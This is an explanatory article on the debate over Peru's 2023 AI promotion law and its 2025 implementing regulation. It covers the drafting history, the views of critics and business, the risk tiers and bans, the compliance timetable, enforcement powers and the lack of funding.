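# Criticism and debate over Peru's AI law and its implementing regulation

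## The 2023 law and the complaint that it only states aims (2022–2023)

Law 31814 is a short Peruvian law that promotes the use of artificial intelligence (AI) for the country's economic and social development. Congress passed it in May 2023, and the official gazette, *El Peruano*, published it on 5 July. *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026), a policy report from the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, identifies Peru as the first country in Latin America with a law devoted to promoting AI. The government published the law's implementing regulation, Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, on 9 September 2025. Critics have attacked both texts, often for conflicting reasons. Some consider the law too weak, while others think the regulation requires too much.

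The difference between a law and a regulation matters to most of these arguments. In Peru, Congress passes a law (*ley*), and the executive then issues a regulation (*reglamento*) with the detail needed to apply it. The regulation ranks below the law. Under the constitution, the president may add detail to a law but may not contradict it or change its nature, so each duty in a regulation needs a basis in the law. Lawyers call this requirement legal cover.

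The Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation (the Secretariat), part of the Prime Minister's office, is in charge of AI. It already ran the state's digital transformation when Congress gave it this role. Critics of the Secretariat and the law include Hiperderecho, a Peruvian non-profit of lawyers and technology specialists who work on human rights online, and Access Now, an international digital rights organisation. Legal scholars have also written about the law's lack of force. Among the business critics, ComexPerú, the foreign trade association, was the most active in Congress, while the Lima Chamber of Commerce commented on the law after it was published.

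### What the law contains

Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023) consists of six principles, five articles and one final provision. The first principle promotes a "risk-based approach" to AI, though the law has no scale of risks. Another promotes wide participation in the debate over AI policy. The principles on "internet governance" and "digital society" concern digital technology in general and barely address AI. A principle on ethical development makes ethics the basis for determining responsibility but doesn't explain what ethics requires. The last principle says that AI "must not" infringe privacy. This is the closest the principles come to a prohibition, but it is worded as a duty on AI itself, not on a company or ministry that a court could hold to it.

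Article 1 states that the law's purpose is to promote AI within the national process of digital transformation, with priority for the person and respect for human rights. Article 2 declares digital talent to be of national interest, along with the use of AI to improve public services, health, education, justice, policing, defence and many other areas. Such a declaration marks a priority but assigns no money. Peruvian legislators make these declarations readily, and on the day they passed the AI bill they also declared a geopark at the Quelccaya glacier to be of national interest. Article 3 defines four terms, and its definition of AI has caused the most problems.

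Article 4 makes the Secretariat the national authority responsible for "directing, evaluating and supervising" the use and promotion of AI. It also lists what the Secretariat should encourage, including the training of professionals, digital infrastructure, good public data and the adoption of ethical guidelines. Article 5 requires the Secretariat to report to Congress every year on the national digital policy and the national AI strategy, and to alert the congressional Intelligence Committee immediately to grave threats to national cybersecurity. The final provision gave the executive 90 working days to issue the regulation. That deadline passed around mid-November 2023, about 22 months before the regulation appeared.

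The law contains no sanctions: it has no list of infractions, no fines and no procedure for people harmed by an AI system to complain. It also places no specific duties on those who build or use AI. The firm duties (to report, to alert and to issue a regulation) all fall on the executive, and the missed deadline shows that little happens when the executive neglects one.

### From bill to law

The law began as bill 2775/2022-CR, proposed by José Cueto Aservi, a member of Congress for Renovación Popular. It went to two committees. The lead committee was the Committee on Decentralisation, which also handles the modernisation of the state. On 9 September 2022, that committee asked the Prime Minister's office for a legal opinion (Congreso de la República, *Oficio N° 0155-2022-2023/CDRGLMGE-CR*, 2022) and sent a similar request to the national science council (CONCYTEC, 2022).

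Hiperderecho's *Comentarios acerca del Proyecto de Ley N° 2775/2022-CR* (2022), the most thorough attack on the bill, is dated 25 January 2022, but it almost certainly dates from January 2023. The letter cites the bill by a number from the parliamentary year that opened in July 2022, and the stated date is more than seven months before the committee sought its first opinions.

Hiperderecho thought promoting new technology was worthwhile but asked the committee to reject this bill, mainly because it addressed no specific public problem. It argued that much of the bill repeated rules already in force. The bill copied several principles from a 2021 decree on digital transformation but damaged them in the process. For example, it left out the decree's wording that the state, business and civil society shape the internet "on an equal footing". The bill also required the Secretariat to promote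 a national AI strategy, although the Secretariat already had a first draft, and most of the bill's explanatory statement came from that draft. The bill provided for an innovation centre that the 2021 decree had already created. Hiperderecho noted that Congress could use its constitutional power to request information on the centre's progress.

The rest of the letter concerned rights. The bill defined AI as a technology that improves services "in favour of people", which Hiperderecho said made a hope part of the definition and hid the harm that AI can do. Hiperderecho cited a warning from the UN human rights chief that systems fed with faulty data may wrongly flag someone as a terrorist or a benefits cheat. It objected to the promotion of AI in justice, policing and defence, where errors can be devastating, and said the bill took no account of the ten principles on AI ethics that UNESCO's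 member states had adopted in November 2021. It also criticised the bill's explanatory statement for listing as a success an AI scheme of the police in Durham, England. According to Hiperderecho, the scheme had well-documented biases, and the police soon suspended it after complaints from local groups.

Business wanted the bill changed rather than rejected. In its March 2023 letter, *Carta Nº 69-2023/GG/COMEXPERU* (2023), ComexPerú urged the same committee to adopt the definition of AI used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments follow. It also wanted Congress to delete a principle of "supervised security" because the principle did not make clear what the state would supervise or how, which might allow interference with free enterprise. ComexPerú proposed replacing it with risk-based standards, since AI covers too many technologies for a single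 rule.

By then the Committee on Science had unanimously approved its own version, on 7 March. The lead committee's majority report followed in May, and the party spokespersons waived the usual publication period so that the full Congress could take up the bill on 25 May. The transcript, Congreso de la República's *12.ª C Sesión* (2023), shows a brief debate in which the chair closed the list of speakers after three members, all in favour. Cueto himself proposed from the floor to rewrite the definition of AI and to replace "supervised security" with risk-based standards, the latter for much the same reasons as ComexPerú. Diana Gonzales, who chaired the lead committee, accepted both changes just before the vote.

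According to Congreso de la República's *Temas tratados en la 12C.a sesión del Pleno del Congreso* (2023), Congress passed the bill by 104 votes to none, with two abstentions, and voted 102 to none, also with two abstentions, to waive the second vote that a bill normally needs. The next day, Congreso de la República's press release *Aprueban el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023) attributed the 104 votes to the committee and said the plenary debate was still to come. It also listed "supervised security" among the principles, although Congress had removed it the day before.

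Hiperderecho got rather little of what it wanted. The law dropped the order to promote a strategy, the article on the innovation centre and the words "in favour of people". Gutiérrez and Hurtado date the strategy's approval to April 2026, much later than the letter implied. But the law kept the borrowed principles, still without the equal footing, as well as the restatement of the Secretariat's role and the list of sensitive fields, including justice and defence. It includes privacy and broad participation, and article 1 mentions transparency, but it omits non-discrimination, explainability and human oversight, all of which are on UNESCO's list. Redrafting could hardly have met the complaint that the bill solved no particular problem, because that was an argument against having the law at all.

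ComexPerú got more of what it wanted. The law left out the "cloud first" policy it sought for the state, but adopted risk-based standards and dropped supervised security. Dropping it left the law weaker on data security. The vice-chair of the Committee on Science had told the plenary that his committee's principles required the state to give priority to data security in public operations "bajo responsabilidad", a Peruvian phrase meaning that officials answer for a failure. The law's principles contain nothing as explicit.

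### A definition that lists benefits

Cueto's late amendment also split the definition in two. The law defines "artificial intelligence" as a general-purpose emerging technology with the potential to improve people's wellbeing, contribute to sustainable economic activity, increase innovation and productivity, and help respond to global challenges. It defines an "AI-based system" as an "electronic-mechanical" system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives set by humans. Such systems can operate with varying degrees of autonomy.

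In Congreso de la República's *Texto sustitutorio*, the committee presents the definition of AI as the one in the OECD's recommendation. According to Gutiérrez and Hurtado's summary of a July 2026 seminar, Gianfranco Mejía, a legal scholar at the Universidad Peruana de Ciencias Aplicadas, said that the law had instead adopted its own definition and that the OECD's 2019 definition was better.

Each side is right about one of the two definitions. The definition of an AI-based system is the OECD's of 2019 almost word for word, except that "electronic-mechanical" replaces "machine-based", an odd choice for something that is mostly software. The definition of AI nearly repeats words Gonzales had used earlier in the debate, when she attributed them to the OECD as an account of AI's potential. The committee seems to have taken a passage on why AI is useful and made it the definition. It fails as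 a definition because electricity and the internet would have met it in their day. It also reintroduces what Hiperderecho had objected to, a definition in which AI is good for people. The practical damage is probably small, because the regulation later attached its duties to AI systems, for which the law had a workable definition.

### Is it more than a declaration?

The most common scholarly complaint is that Law 31814 is declarative, meaning that it states aims and principles but creates no enforceable duties. Mejía made this complaint at the 2026 seminar, describing the law as brief, made up of principles and without concrete obligations. He credited it for coming first, but doubted whether the Secretariat had the standing and resources to deal with a technology that affects every ministry.

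Carrasco Delgado (2025), in *Justicia y algoritmos*, applied the complaint to the courts. Article 139 of the constitution requires due process, reasoned judgments and a judge designated in advance by law. A judge who relies on an opaque model may be unable to reconstruct why it gave its answer, in which case the reasons in the judgment are not the real ones. The 2023 law names justice among the fields that AI should improve, but it has no rules on explaining a system's output, human review or testing for bias. Carrasco Delgado proposed a separate chapter on judicial AI, under which AI could only assist a human judge, independent auditors would check the algorithms, and the parties could challenge an automated decision.

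The law's text supports her central point, but she gets some details wrong. She lists non-discrimination among its guiding principles, but it is not one of them, so the law contains less than she says. She also says the Secretariat only promotes policy, but article 4 has it supervise as well, though it has no means to make that supervision effective. The constitution binds judges regardless of the AI law, so a judgment without real reasons could be challenged before 2023 and still can be. The gap is more in guidance and prevention than in the right to a reasoned judgment. Her article predates the publication of the regulation, so it assesses only the law.

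Núñez Pesantes (2025), in *Enfoque peruano sobre la inteligencia artificial*, went further and concluded from a review of 35 articles that Peru had no specific regulation of AI and urgently needed to leave the "declarative stage". This adds little to the case because Peru already had specific rules, even if one can call them weak. When the article came out in December 2025, Law 31814 was more than two years old and the government had published the regulation three months before.

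Defenders of the law reply that Congress set out to promote AI, as the law's title indicates, and did so. Gonzales told the plenary that the law was a "first step" that did not exhaust the subject, and Cueto added that such a fast-moving technology would need new rules every few years. A year later, ComexPerú (2024) took the same position when it wrote to Congress opposing a further AI bill, arguing that the existing rules were meant to promote AI and that anything more belonged in the regulation.

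Businesses generally welcomed the law. *La Cámara*, the magazine of the Lima Chamber of Commerce, called it a historic milestone in "Ley de IA será un pilar para mejora de servicios públicos" and expected AI to become a pillar of better public services. It also cautioned that citizens and institutions would need training, data protection would need constant attention, and the Secretariat would need money and experts.

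The reply answers the charge that Congress tried to regulate AI and botched it, but it answers Gonzales's own case less convincingly. She told the plenary that Peru still had no law specifically regulating AI, and she cited a UN recommendation that states adopt legal frameworks to prevent and limit harm to human rights. Law 31814 contains no such framework, and Congress left the executive to supply one by decree. That put the drafters of the regulation in an awkward position, because if the law was meant only to promote AI, it gave them less legal basis for imposing duties on private companies.

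## Drafting the regulation: whom it should bind and at what cost (2024–September 2025)

The executive published its first draft of the regulation, *Reglamento de la Ley N° 31814*, on 2 May 2024 and took comments until 1 June. The draft closely followed the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and sets stricter rules for the more dangerous ones. Peru's draft had four levels of risk, banned the uses in the top level and placed ten duties on anyone running a high-risk system. These included having an independent third party evaluate the risk controls and keeping automatic logs for at least six months.

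### Did the first draft cover companies?

According to Gutiérrez and Hurtado, Mejía told the 2026 seminar that the first draft covered only the public sector. Anaís Zavala, a regulation specialist at the Secretariat, had told Congress's science committee the same on 28 April 2025 (Congreso de la República, *Comisión de Ciencia, Innovación y Tecnología, 16.ª sesión ordinaria*, transcript, 2025).

The draft's wording contradicts them both. Article 2 listed public bodies, state companies, civil society, citizens, academia and "the private sector, where applicable". The draft defined an implementer as any person or legal entity that used an AI system for more than personal activities, and the ten duties had no exception for companies. The ban on "unacceptable" uses applied throughout the country.

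The mistake is understandable, because private firms were covered only through a cross-reference to Emergency Decree 006-2020, which created the national system for digital transformation, and the words "where applicable" left it unclear which duties a firm had. The drafters may well have had only the state in mind, but their text also covered private firms.

### The comments of May 2024

On 31 May 2024 the digital rights groups Access Now and Hiperderecho sent a joint response, *Comentarios al Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley 31814* (2024). They read article 2 as including companies but wanted the government to make this clear. They argued that an AI system can damage people's rights whoever runs it, so exempting private firms would be unjustified unequal treatment.

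They also found the draft impractical. It gave no time to adapt existing systems, whereas the EU allowed six months for banned uses and two years for high-risk ones. It made no allowance for small firms either. It required every implementer to have a diverse, multidisciplinary team and assumed that each had senior managers and operating staff.

The groups also objected to the definition of an implementer, which seemed to cover anyone who used AI at work. A shopkeeper with a chatbot could fall into the same class as a bank that scored loan applicants. Yet implementers had almost all the duties, including some that only a system's designer could perform. The groups asked for separate definitions of developers, importers and distributors.

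Access Now and Hiperderecho's main request on rights was a human rights impact assessment before anyone deployed a system. The draft mentioned only an "ethical impact" assessment, which it did not define. The two groups distrusted this reliance on ethics, citing an inventory of more than 170 competing sets of AI ethics proposals. They would have preferred to drop the risk-based design, because it treats rights as something to balance against innovation. If it stayed, they wanted a ban on criminal profiling and on biometric recognition of people in public spaces. They also wanted more detail in the list of AI systems that each public body would have to submit every three months for publication.

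The telecoms regulator, Osiptel, commented on the same day. In its report, *Comentarios al Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*, Obregón and Espinoza Chavez (2024) also thought the definition of an implementer described a user. They doubted that all the high-risk duties could apply to private telecoms companies, which already used AI for customer service and network monitoring. The draft let implementers prove compliance by buying systems with independent certificates, but many AI products had none. Osiptel was also concerned about the state's costs, because sharing computing capacity among public bodies would probably require new investment and training their staff would need funding.

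### The second draft and the missing figures

The Secretariat received about a thousand contributions and wrote a second draft. Later in 2024 it asked the Multisectoral Commission on Regulatory Quality, a government body that reviews proposed rules, to exempt the draft from regulatory impact analysis. This analysis studies a rule's costs and benefits. According to Zavala, the commission refused because the new draft covered private firms as well as the state.

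The government therefore consulted again. It published a second draft on 19 November 2024, according to *Nuevo proyecto de reglamento de la Ley N° 31814*. The online consultation lasted only ten working days, from 25 November to 6 December, but the Secretariat received more than 2,300 contributions. Zavala said it had accepted over 60% of them "wholly or partially", a figure that could include many minor changes. Mejía thought this draft demanded more of private firms than a law meant to promote AI could support.

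Business had an indirect voice at the April 2025 hearing through Niubox, a consultancy with technology clients. Its staff had studied 109 AI bills in Latin America and reported that about half aimed to regulate AI, while only 10.3% offered incentives for investment or training. Bruno Fernández de Córdova, who leads its public affairs work in Peru, wanted rules that suited local companies. But he didn't oppose duties on firms, and he asked Congress to help carry out the regulation rather than change the rules again. *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam* (Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues, 2025), a later Niubox report, criticised "technopanic" in the region but credited Peru's regulation with first steps towards balancing risk and innovation. Niubox's clients benefit from light rules, so its approval suggests the final text did not alarm them much.

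Zavala expected approval in June 2025, but the president did not sign the decree until 8 September. The Prime Minister's office issued it as *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025). Its recitals cite the commission's favourable opinion on the impact analysis, but the decree does not estimate what compliance would cost firms or public bodies. At the hearing, Zavala had no exact figure for the state's implementation budget either. Without these figures, the duties in the regulation are the best evidence of the burden it imposes.

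### What public bodies and firms must do

The final regulation has one chapter of duties for public bodies and another for the private sector.

| Subject | Public bodies (articles 28–30) | Private firms (articles 31–32) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal rules | Approve a policy on safe, responsible and ethical use of AI | Set policies and procedures on security, privacy, transparency and accountability |
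| Technical standard | Follow ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, when developing systems | No duty to adopt a particular standard |
| Security | Manage risks and incidents, build in privacy, and audit systems before and during use | No separate list of measures |
| Records and openness | Publish the source code of publicly funded systems | Keep a current record of how each high-risk system works, its data sources and its expected social and ethical impacts |
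| Staff | Improve digital skills | Promote awareness of AI risks |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems | Trained staff who can stop, correct or overrule the system in significant decisions on matters such as health, justice and finance | The same |
| Impact assessment of high-risk systems | Mandatory before development or deployment | Voluntary |

Under article 25, both groups must also tell users in advance what a high-risk system is for and what kinds of decisions it can make. If those decisions affect human rights, the people concerned must get an explanation.

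The private duties are much lighter than in the first draft. The third-party evaluation and the six-month logs are gone, for instance. Making the impact assessment voluntary also gives firms a reason not to do one. A firm that does an assessment must document its findings and keep them for at least three years, and a court or regulator may ask for them. If it finds a risk to human rights, it has to act on it. A firm that does no assessment avoids these obligations and loses only the chance of official recognition. The record-keeping duty partly makes up for this, because a firm can hardly write down a system's expected social impacts without studying them at all, but it doesn't require the same search for harm or the same corrections before launch.

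### The timetable

The regulation took effect on 22 January 2026, but the transparency rules and the two chapters of duties apply in stages. The bans on certain uses are not staged, so they applied from that date.

| Deadline | Public bodies | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2026 | The executive, Congress, the courts and autonomous constitutional bodies | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
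| 10 September 2027 | Regional governments, public universities, the public health insurer, state companies and certain other bodies | Transport, commerce and labour; small firms |
| 10 September 2028 | Municipalities of types A to C | Production, agriculture, energy and mining; microenterprises |
| 10 September 2029 | None | All other uses |

Compliance is optional for the remaining municipalities. Gutiérrez and Hurtado put the last deadline for the private sector in September 2030, but four years after the regulation was published is September 2029.

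Small firms' compliance deadlines depend on their annual sales, measured in a tax unit called the UIT. Firms with sales above 150 and up to 1,700 units have two years, and microenterprises, with sales up to 150 units, have three. This helps a small clinic or lender, whose larger competitors had only one year. In other sectors, small firms can get less time than large ones. Read literally, the regulation requires a small mining firm to comply in 2027 and a large one in 2028. In sectors the timetable does not name, a small firm has until 2027 and a large one until 2029. The drafters surely didn't intend this, and the Secretariat could reasonably let small firms use whichever date is later, but the regulation has no such rule.

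### Which requests the government granted

Access Now and Hiperderecho got much of what they wanted on practical points. The final regulation expressly includes private organisations, distinguishes between developers, implementers and users, and gives everyone time to adapt. It also replaces the medium and low risk levels, which the groups had criticised as undefined, with a single category of "acceptable" risk. It now clearly requires human oversight for many high-risk decisions and describes the training and powers that the people responsible for oversight need. Small firms got more time to comply in some sectors, but their duties are no lighter.

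The results on rights were mixed. The government kept the risk-based design and banned predicting crimes from personal profiles and some biometric identification in public, though with exceptions. Public bodies, but not firms, must now assess the impact of high-risk systems. The groups had opposed this kind of unequal treatment.

The final text is weaker in two ways than the draft the groups criticised. It drops the duty to submit a list of AI systems every three months, which would have been the most useful tool for outsiders who want to know what the state uses. Its high-risk list also no longer names systems that help judges interpret the law or decide cases, the use that worried Carrasco Delgado and for which the groups had wanted stronger safeguards. A general clause on threats to fundamental rights may still cover such systems, but someone would have to argue that it does.

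Osiptel also got some of what it requested. The government dropped the certificates and the principle of shared computing capacity, and the general clause keeps the list of risks open to new technology.

### Did the regulation come too early?

Peru regulated AI before it had an approved national strategy. Gutiérrez and Hurtado contrast this with Chile and Colombia, which began with ethical frameworks and strategies and left binding rules for later. Mejía told their seminar that without a strategy, the Peruvian state had made disconnected technology investments, duplicated work and done little to track the effects of AI. He also thought the lack of a strategy explained why the regulation contains so much on governance that would normally belong in one. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues noted that a draft strategy had existed since 2021, and cited another organisation's work to warn that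 rules without strong institutions can become rhetoric.

The best reply is that waiting had not produced a strategy. The draft had gone unapproved for four years when the regulation set a one-year deadline. The government then approved the strategy in April 2026, five months early and before the first duties applied in September. Most of those duties hardly depend on a strategy. A hospital doesn't need to know the government's investment priorities to make sure doctors can overrule a diagnostic system. When the committee's acting chair asked whether promotion or regulation should come first, Fernández de Córdova himself said that the two could proceed in parallel.

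The objection is stronger when it concerns practical guidance. The regulation gave the Secretariat 180 working days to approve ethical guidelines, which ended around the start of June 2026. The guidelines were still pending when Gutiérrez and Hurtado wrote in August, a month before the first deadline. The regulation also leaves further rules on impact assessments and transparency to the Secretariat. Organisations with early deadlines had good reason to complain if they had to comply before they knew the details, but faster guidance or a later deadline would fix that without giving up the regulation.

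### Can a law that promotes AI support bans?

Osiptel raised the problem of legal basis in its comments on the first draft. Obregón and Espinoza Chavez wrote that bans restrict rights and so must first appear in the law. They chose not to pursue the argument, but added that officials may do only what the rules allow, while private parties may do anything the law does not forbid. Mejía considers the question open and expects firms facing enforcement to argue that the duties lack a legal basis.

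Zavala, answering for the government, told the committee that the 2023 law does not specify whom it covers, but that it puts people and human rights first, and the state cannot protect those rights in the public sector alone. She also relied on Emergency Decree 006-2020. Its article 6, which Access Now and Hiperderecho quote, applies the rules on digital transformation to companies "where applicable". This is her stronger argument, because emergency decrees in Peru have the force of law.

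The 2023 law provides more basis for adding rules through the regulation than the word "promote" suggests. It calls for risk-based security standards and has the Secretariat supervise the use of AI, and supervision makes little sense without rules to check against. ComexPerú also argued in 2024 that anything beyond promotion belonged in the regulation, which makes it harder for business to argue that the regulation could add nothing.

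These arguments probably suffice for modest duties such as keeping records or informing users, but they are weaker for the bans. The emergency decree helps to establish who must follow the rules but not what the rules may prohibit. Article 7 of the regulation explains the law's risk principle as identifying threats and estimating their likelihood and impact, which describes risk assessment rather than prohibition. The legal basis is therefore stronger for impact assessments than for the bans, yet the government made the assessments voluntary for firms and the bans binding. A firm could challenge a ban under the constitutional rule that nobody may be prevented from doing what the law does not prohibit. The state's best defence would be that another law, such as the data protection law, already forbids the conduct, but then the ban would add little.

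Public bodies have less room to object, since the executive can instruct its own ministries. Its authority over the courts is more doubtful. In 2024, Access Now and Hiperderecho warned that applying the regulation to judicial work could breach the separation of powers, and asked the government to limit it to administrative work. The final timetable includes the judiciary without distinguishing between the two.

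## The published regulation: loose wording, weak powers and no new money (September 2025–December 2026)

Whatever their legal basis, the bans in article 23 took effect in January 2026. They form the top level of a three-level scale. Article 22 prohibits uses of AI that harm fundamental rights or wellbeing in an irreversible, significant and negative way. It allows high-risk uses under conditions and treats everything else as acceptable. Article 23 then lists the prohibited uses:

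- influencing people's decisions through deception or manipulation, especially with subliminal techniques or by exploiting cognitive, emotional or socioeconomic vulnerabilities
- giving a system the capacity to kill without human supervision, in civilian life
- mass surveillance that has no legal basis, or that has or could have a disproportionate effect on fundamental rights
- inferring race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexuality from biometric data, and rating people in ways that lead to discriminatory or disproportionate results
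- live biometric identification "for the categorisation" of people in public places, with exceptions
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality

Investigators may still use AI to help judge whether someone took part in an existing crime, as long as the system relies on verifiable facts and a human oversees it.

Article 24 lists the high-risk uses, which include running critical national assets such as power and telecoms networks, assessing schoolchildren, hiring and dismissing workers, granting social benefits, scoring people for credit and suggesting medical diagnoses. A general clause adds other uses that threaten fundamental rights and are either likely to discriminate or hard for humans to oversee. The official gazette printed this list with errors. It jumps from item b to item e, and an entry on inferring people's emotions at work or in schools runs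 on from the item on diagnosis without a space.

### CELE's critique of the wording

In June 2026 CELE, a centre for the study of free expression at the University of Palermo in Argentina, published a critique of these lists, *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú*. The paper objects first that the ban on manipulation does not clearly distinguish it from legitimate persuasion. Depending on how the authority reads it, the ban could cover news recommendation algorithms, targeted political advertising or a chatbot that argues for a position. CELE thinks such vagueness may discourage lawful speech and conflicts with the principle of legality, under which people must be able to know in advance what the state forbids.

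CELE concedes that the EU's ban is also hard to apply, because nobody can easily prove that a person would otherwise have decided differently. But the EU requires that the manipulation cause harm or be likely to, a condition missing from Peru's article 23. A company could argue that article 22 supplies a harm condition, and that an ordinary advert doesn't meet it because it does no irreversible harm. But article 23 prohibits any system with a listed purpose, so the authority could equally decide that the list applies without any further condition.

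Developers and implementers who are unsure whether a system counts as prohibited or high-risk can ask the Secretariat under articles 23.3 and 24.2, and article 8 makes the Secretariat's opinions on the meaning of AI rules binding. A firm could therefore get an answer before it launched a product. However, the regulation sets no deadline for a reply. It also doesn't require the Secretariat to publish its answers, although public answers would reduce the vagueness much more than private ones. People affected by a system, such as voters or journalists, have no equivalent right to ask.

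The lawyer Espinoza Montero (2026) argues in *La inteligencia artificial en el Perú* that flexible principles, supplemented by technical standards, work better than rigid regulation, but she wants a single definition of AI. The 2023 law calls it a general-purpose technology, the regulation calls it a scientific discipline, and the government's website calls it a field of computing. Her case for flexibility is persuasive for duties such as record-keeping, where a firm can improve its practice over time. It is much less persuasive for a ban, because a firm has to know beforehand whether it may use the system at all.

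### Surveillance and faces in the crowd

CELE also criticises the ban on mass surveillance because it appears to permit surveillance that has a legal basis. It says Congress has repeatedly passed surveillance rules whose compatibility with human rights standards is doubtful. CELE's conclusion that the regulation legitimises mass surveillance goes too far, because even surveillance with a legal basis remains prohibited if its effect on rights is disproportionate. The main weakness is that nobody has to check proportionality in advance, which CELE's proposals for prior approval by a judge and periodic review would address. These safeguards would be secure only if Congress put them in a law, since a decree cannot override surveillance powers that Congress grants.

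Article 4, which CELE does not discuss, may matter more. It exempts AI for national defence and security from the whole regulation if the system complies with principles such as proportionality, non-discrimination and accountability. An intelligence agency could therefore argue that article 23 does not apply to it.

CELE's criticism of the rules on live biometric identification is stronger. The exceptions cover checks of a person's digital identity and the preliminary investigation of many crimes, from murder and kidnapping to aggravated robbery, extortion, illegal mining and crimes against public administration. The regulation doesn't require a judge's permission. The EU's exceptions are narrower and require prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. CELE fears the police could use the technology at protests if they were investigating some of the participants. Peru's criminal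 code makes this plausible, because its crimes against public administration include using violence against officials and disobeying them.

The ban may also be narrower than CELE assumes. Article 23 bans live identification only "for the categorisation" of people, which means sorting them into groups. Read literally, it might not cover a camera that only matches faces against a list of names. But the exceptions suggest that the drafters meant to ban identification in general, since checking an identity or finding a suspect has little to do with categories. The Secretariat could settle this with a binding opinion.

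CELE also objects that Peru's rules never name freedom of expression or anonymity as limits on AI. Omitting freedom of expression has little legal effect, because article 7 requires respect for all the fundamental rights in the constitution and in human rights treaties. Those rights include freedom of expression, but it is less clear that they include anonymity.

### Where CELE misreads the rules

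CELE is wrong to say that the transparency duties fall mainly on private actors and that the state has no equivalent ones. Article 25 applies to developers and implementers, and article 6 defines both to include public bodies. The timetable also gives public bodies dates for complying with article 25. On paper the state has more duties than companies do. CELE could have objected instead that compliance is optional for the smallest municipalities, or that the government dropped the proposed public list of the state's AI systems.

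Its comparison with the EU is also partly wrong. CELE correctly notes that the EU bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV, and that Peru has no equivalent ban. But it wrongly says that Peru does not expressly regulate systems that infer emotions at work or in schools. Article 24 lists them as high-risk, in the entry that the gazette ran together with medical diagnosis. Peru therefore allows these systems under conditions, while the EU bans them. Both make exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

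Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, and the EU prohibits them only if they break another rule, such as the ban on manipulation. Peru's lists do not mention elections, but the gap is smaller than CELE describes, because CELE says the Act bans these systems. CELE understates the gap on courts by counting the administration of justice among Peru's high-risk sectors, although article 24 doesn't name it.

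### Who can punish a breach

Under article 35, the Secretariat can request information about a system, make recommendations and issue technical alerts, but it cannot fine anyone. The regulation sets no penalty for ignoring the Secretariat's requests. If the Secretariat finds a breach, articles 8 and 34 require it to inform an authority that can act. The executive could hardly have created fines by decree, because in Peru only a rule with the rank of law can give an office the power to punish, and Law 31814 defines no infractions. Later proposals to add sanctions have therefore come as bills.

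Suppose a private bank's scoring system refuses someone a loan. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, unless the system only detects fraud. Since 10 September 2026, the bank has had to tell applicants beforehand what the system does, keep a record of its data and logic, and have trained staff who can overrule it in decisions with a significant impact. If the decision affects human rights, the bank must also explain the main factors behind it in plain language. The bank might argue that an ordinary refusal doesn't affect human rights, since nobody has a human right to a loan, but a refusal based on sex or ethnicity would affect them. The regulation doesn't give the applicant an explicit right to demand that a person review the decision.

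If the bank gives no explanation, the applicant can report it through the Secretariat's online channel or go directly to the authorities named in article 36. The fines below come from Peru's data protection law and consumer code, and are set in tax units (UIT), the same units the regulation uses for its sales thresholds.

| Authority | What the applicant would complain about | What could follow |
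|---|---|---|
| The Secretariat | A breach of the AI regulation | A request for information, a recommendation or a referral, but no fine |
| The data protection authority | False or unlawfully used personal data, or refusal of access to it | A fine of up to 100 UIT, roughly half a million soles, and an order to correct the data |
| Indecopi, the consumer protection agency | Discrimination or misleading information | A fine of up to 450 UIT, well over 2 million soles, and corrective measures |
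| The cybercrime police | A crime, such as someone else borrowing in the applicant's name | A criminal investigation |

The data protection law also bars significant decisions based only on automated profiling. But it makes an exception for negotiating a contract, which probably covers a loan application, though the applicant may still present their side. At a state-owned bank, whose duties begin in 2027, the Secretariat would have to report the officials responsible to the Comptroller General, who audits public bodies.

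The applicant's chances thus depend on finding a breach of some other law. A bank might use accurate data lawfully and treat everyone equally, yet keep no record of how its system works and let nobody overrule it. The Secretariat could refer the case, but the receiving authority's rules might contain no infraction that fits. Critics are therefore right that the AI duties currently lack penalties of their own, although firms that use AI can still be fined under other laws. *IA y regulación en Perú* (Aynosa, 2026) describes AI as a regulatory risk for business, greatest where it affects people's rights, safety or access to services.

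Indecopi's own use of AI is disputed. The agency approved guidelines on the ethical use of AI in 2025, according to a database at the Universidad de los Andes (Uniandes), and has used AI in some investigations. In July 2026, Rosales Diaz (2026) reported in *Uso de IA en procesos sancionadores* that a document from the Prime Minister's office had reopened the debate over whether Indecopi may use AI in cases that can end in a penalty. Specialists disagreed, and a bank facing a penalty could well object that Indecopi is not allowed to use AI in such cases.

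### Duties without a budget

Article 2 of the decree requires public bodies to pay for implementing the regulation out of their existing budgets, with no additional money from the Treasury. Those budgets have to cover all their new duties, from staff training to security audits. The decree also sets no budget or staffing level for the Secretariat's supervision.

Peruvian decrees often have such a clause. The national cybersecurity strategy of November 2026 has one too. Bedoya Ramos (2026), in *Gobierno publica Estrategia Nacional de Ciberseguridad*, quoted a specialist who wanted a dedicated budget line because "there is no free protection". The Secretariat must also supervise that strategy, according to Correo's *PCM aprueba Estrategia Nacional de Ciberseguridad 2026-2030 para proteger activos digitales* (2026). It took on this additional national task little more than a year after the AI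 regulation was published.

The state also lacks good data. León Pacheco (2025) argues in *IA en el Perú*, a report for Hiperderecho, that the regulation assumes public bodies can build AI systems when most don't have the reliable data to do so. In the government's draft strategy on data governance, the state scored an average of 1.88 out of 5 for data management. Only 11% of ministries, probably two of 19, had a data governance officer. By July 2025, 96 of 378 public bodies had not opened an account on the national open data platform. The Prime Minister's office, which houses the Secretariat, had no datasets there. The state met one of its seven public data targets for 2024, missed three and had no result for the other three.

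The report is inconsistent about two other figures. León Pacheco writes that 37% of ministries published no datasets and 79% did not use open data, but her table gives those percentages for the ministries that did. The text is more likely to be right, because she writes that autonomous bodies such as the Constitutional Court did even worse. Their figures in the table are higher, at 60% and 90%, which is worse only if the table counts failures.

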